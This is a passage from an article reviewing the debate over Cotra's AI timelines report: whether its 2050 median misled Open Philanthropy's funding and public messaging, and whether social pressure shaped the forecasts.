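Karnofsky reproduced the report's main chart in his summary for lay readers and told them that, from almost every angle, the report gave a high probability of transformative AI this century. Open Philanthropy's list of key staff writings put the report first under AI timelines, just ahead of Davidson's report. In 2022, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he expected the report to affect millions of dollars in funding.

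It's less clear that the report changed anyone's mind at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote in 2025 that the probabilities he published in 2021, with a median of 2060, broadly matched what he had thought for several years before. If so, he held roughly the same view before Cotra started. The report gave him a detailed argument for it that he could show to other people. Cotra thought the main use of such work outside her own community was to establish that transformative AI "really could be soon" and that it isn't crazy to think so.

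### Did the report make funders expect AI too late?

Yudkowsky wrote his 2025 post to test a charge he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy had reached bad forecasts by bad reasoning, with Cotra's 30-year median as the main example, and that these forecasts determined its funding. He recalled staff telling him in person that the report was representative of the organisation's view. He said they also told him that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, should expect funding decisions to start from similar views.

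He asked for evidence that anybody who expected AI sooner had real power over grants before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He said beforehand that showing the organisation had tolerated internal debate would not be enough. He thought its public statements about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 made things worse, and compared them to an expert in an expensive suit who, as passengers start moving to the lifeboats, announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink within the week.

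Several people who had worked with or for Open Philanthropy replied. One researcher, whose earlier group Open Philanthropy had funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" fairly summarised its view around 2020, but added that Cotra's report was only one of several, and that another had given much later dates and Davidson's earlier ones. Someone who had worked on the engineering for Davidson's model said that the basic argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

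The same researcher thought the forecast had made little difference to grants for technical research. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on its safety, so a grant can change more. Funders therefore plan for early dates even when they think later ones are more likely. Another commenter thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at AI arriving in less than 30 years. The commenter cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that he wouldn't have given AI such high priority if he had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years below 10%.

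Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, wrote that he had spent a lot of time asking what it should do if transformative AI were ten, five or three years away. He now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031. He accepted that his old forecast might count as bad, but he didn't think it had led to bad decisions. Many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and he thinks following their advice would often have been worse.

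The strongest part of this defence is the 2016 post, because Karnofsky published it years before the debate about the report. The rest consists of people's memories of their own decisions, and nobody in the discussion sorted the grants by the dates they were meant for. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that Cotra's median determined how the money was spent.

Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is better supported. The 2050 median was Open Philanthropy's most prominent forecast, and some people close to the organisation privately expected AI much sooner. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that close advisers had expected it within 10 to 20 years. Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They worried that others would conclude AI was important to get involved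 in without concluding that it was dangerous.

Whether the publicity did harm depends on what people would otherwise have believed. Most people in 2020 thought human-level AI was very far off or didn't think about it, and a median of 2050 would have seemed early to them. Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy's influence made it harder for people with more urgent warnings to be heard, and that only ChatGPT changed this. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

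He made the same charge against "Oxford EA", the effective altruism community in Oxford. Toby Ord answered with the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for when human-level AI would arrive. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034.

Calling the forecast too late also assumes that we know when AI will arrive. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. He still finds a median of about 2050 reasonable for that, though his own median is about 2045.

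### Social pressure

Yudkowsky also criticised how the organisation reached its beliefs. He thought its staff were earnest but didn't treat keeping a forecast free of "what plays well with our funders and friends" as the hard problem it was. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed. He had seen the reports as honest attempts to work something out in public, flawed but helpful, and thought their coming from a big funder was a smaller problem.

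A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a sharper version of the criticism in 2026. Alexander had written that misestimating one parameter ruined the forecast. The commenter suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, without anyone intending to deceive, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable again. As evidence, the commenter noted that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mostly to thinking and talking with people rather than to events.

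Alexander replied that he had considered this and come to believe it less. Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little room to choose. She rounded its rate down, but he thought the forecast would have been far too late even if she had rounded up. In the worked example, faster algorithms alone bring the date forward by only about three years if Cotra's 1,000-fold limit stays, which supports his view.

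But Cotra also chose the limit, the weights and the size of the model. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update contains about five changes that bring the date forward, and none of them simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo got 2030 from the same spreadsheet, and Hobbhahn got 2036 in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Cotra could therefore have reached a much earlier date if she had found one believable. That doesn't show that social pressure stopped her, and the commenter admitted that the hypothesis is very hard to disprove.

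Open Philanthropy funded some of the outside forecasters who looked at AI in those years, and they were far more sceptical than its staff, as the superforecasters' low estimates of training budgets show. This is some evidence against the idea that its money pushed forecasts towards its own view.

Yudkowsky answered that large organisations like to look open to criticism, but only from the more cautious side. He cited Open Philanthropy's contest for essays challenging its views on AI, where, by his account, all the prize money went to arguments for later dates or lower risk. A commenter on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* had the same impression and asked the organisation to state its current views alongside the results. Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky that, as far as they knew, Open Philanthropy hadn't been excited about the winning entries.

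Cotra discussed the pressures on her in the 2022 update. A big revision would make people think less of her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to revise too slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, which also made their choice of career look better. In two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, though most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too early. She also noticed that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been.

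In 2025, Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo: if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, why not admit that forecasters start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it? Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this and that his own intuitions still play a central role. But he thought that working with Cotra's model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, though he said it was hard to be sure.
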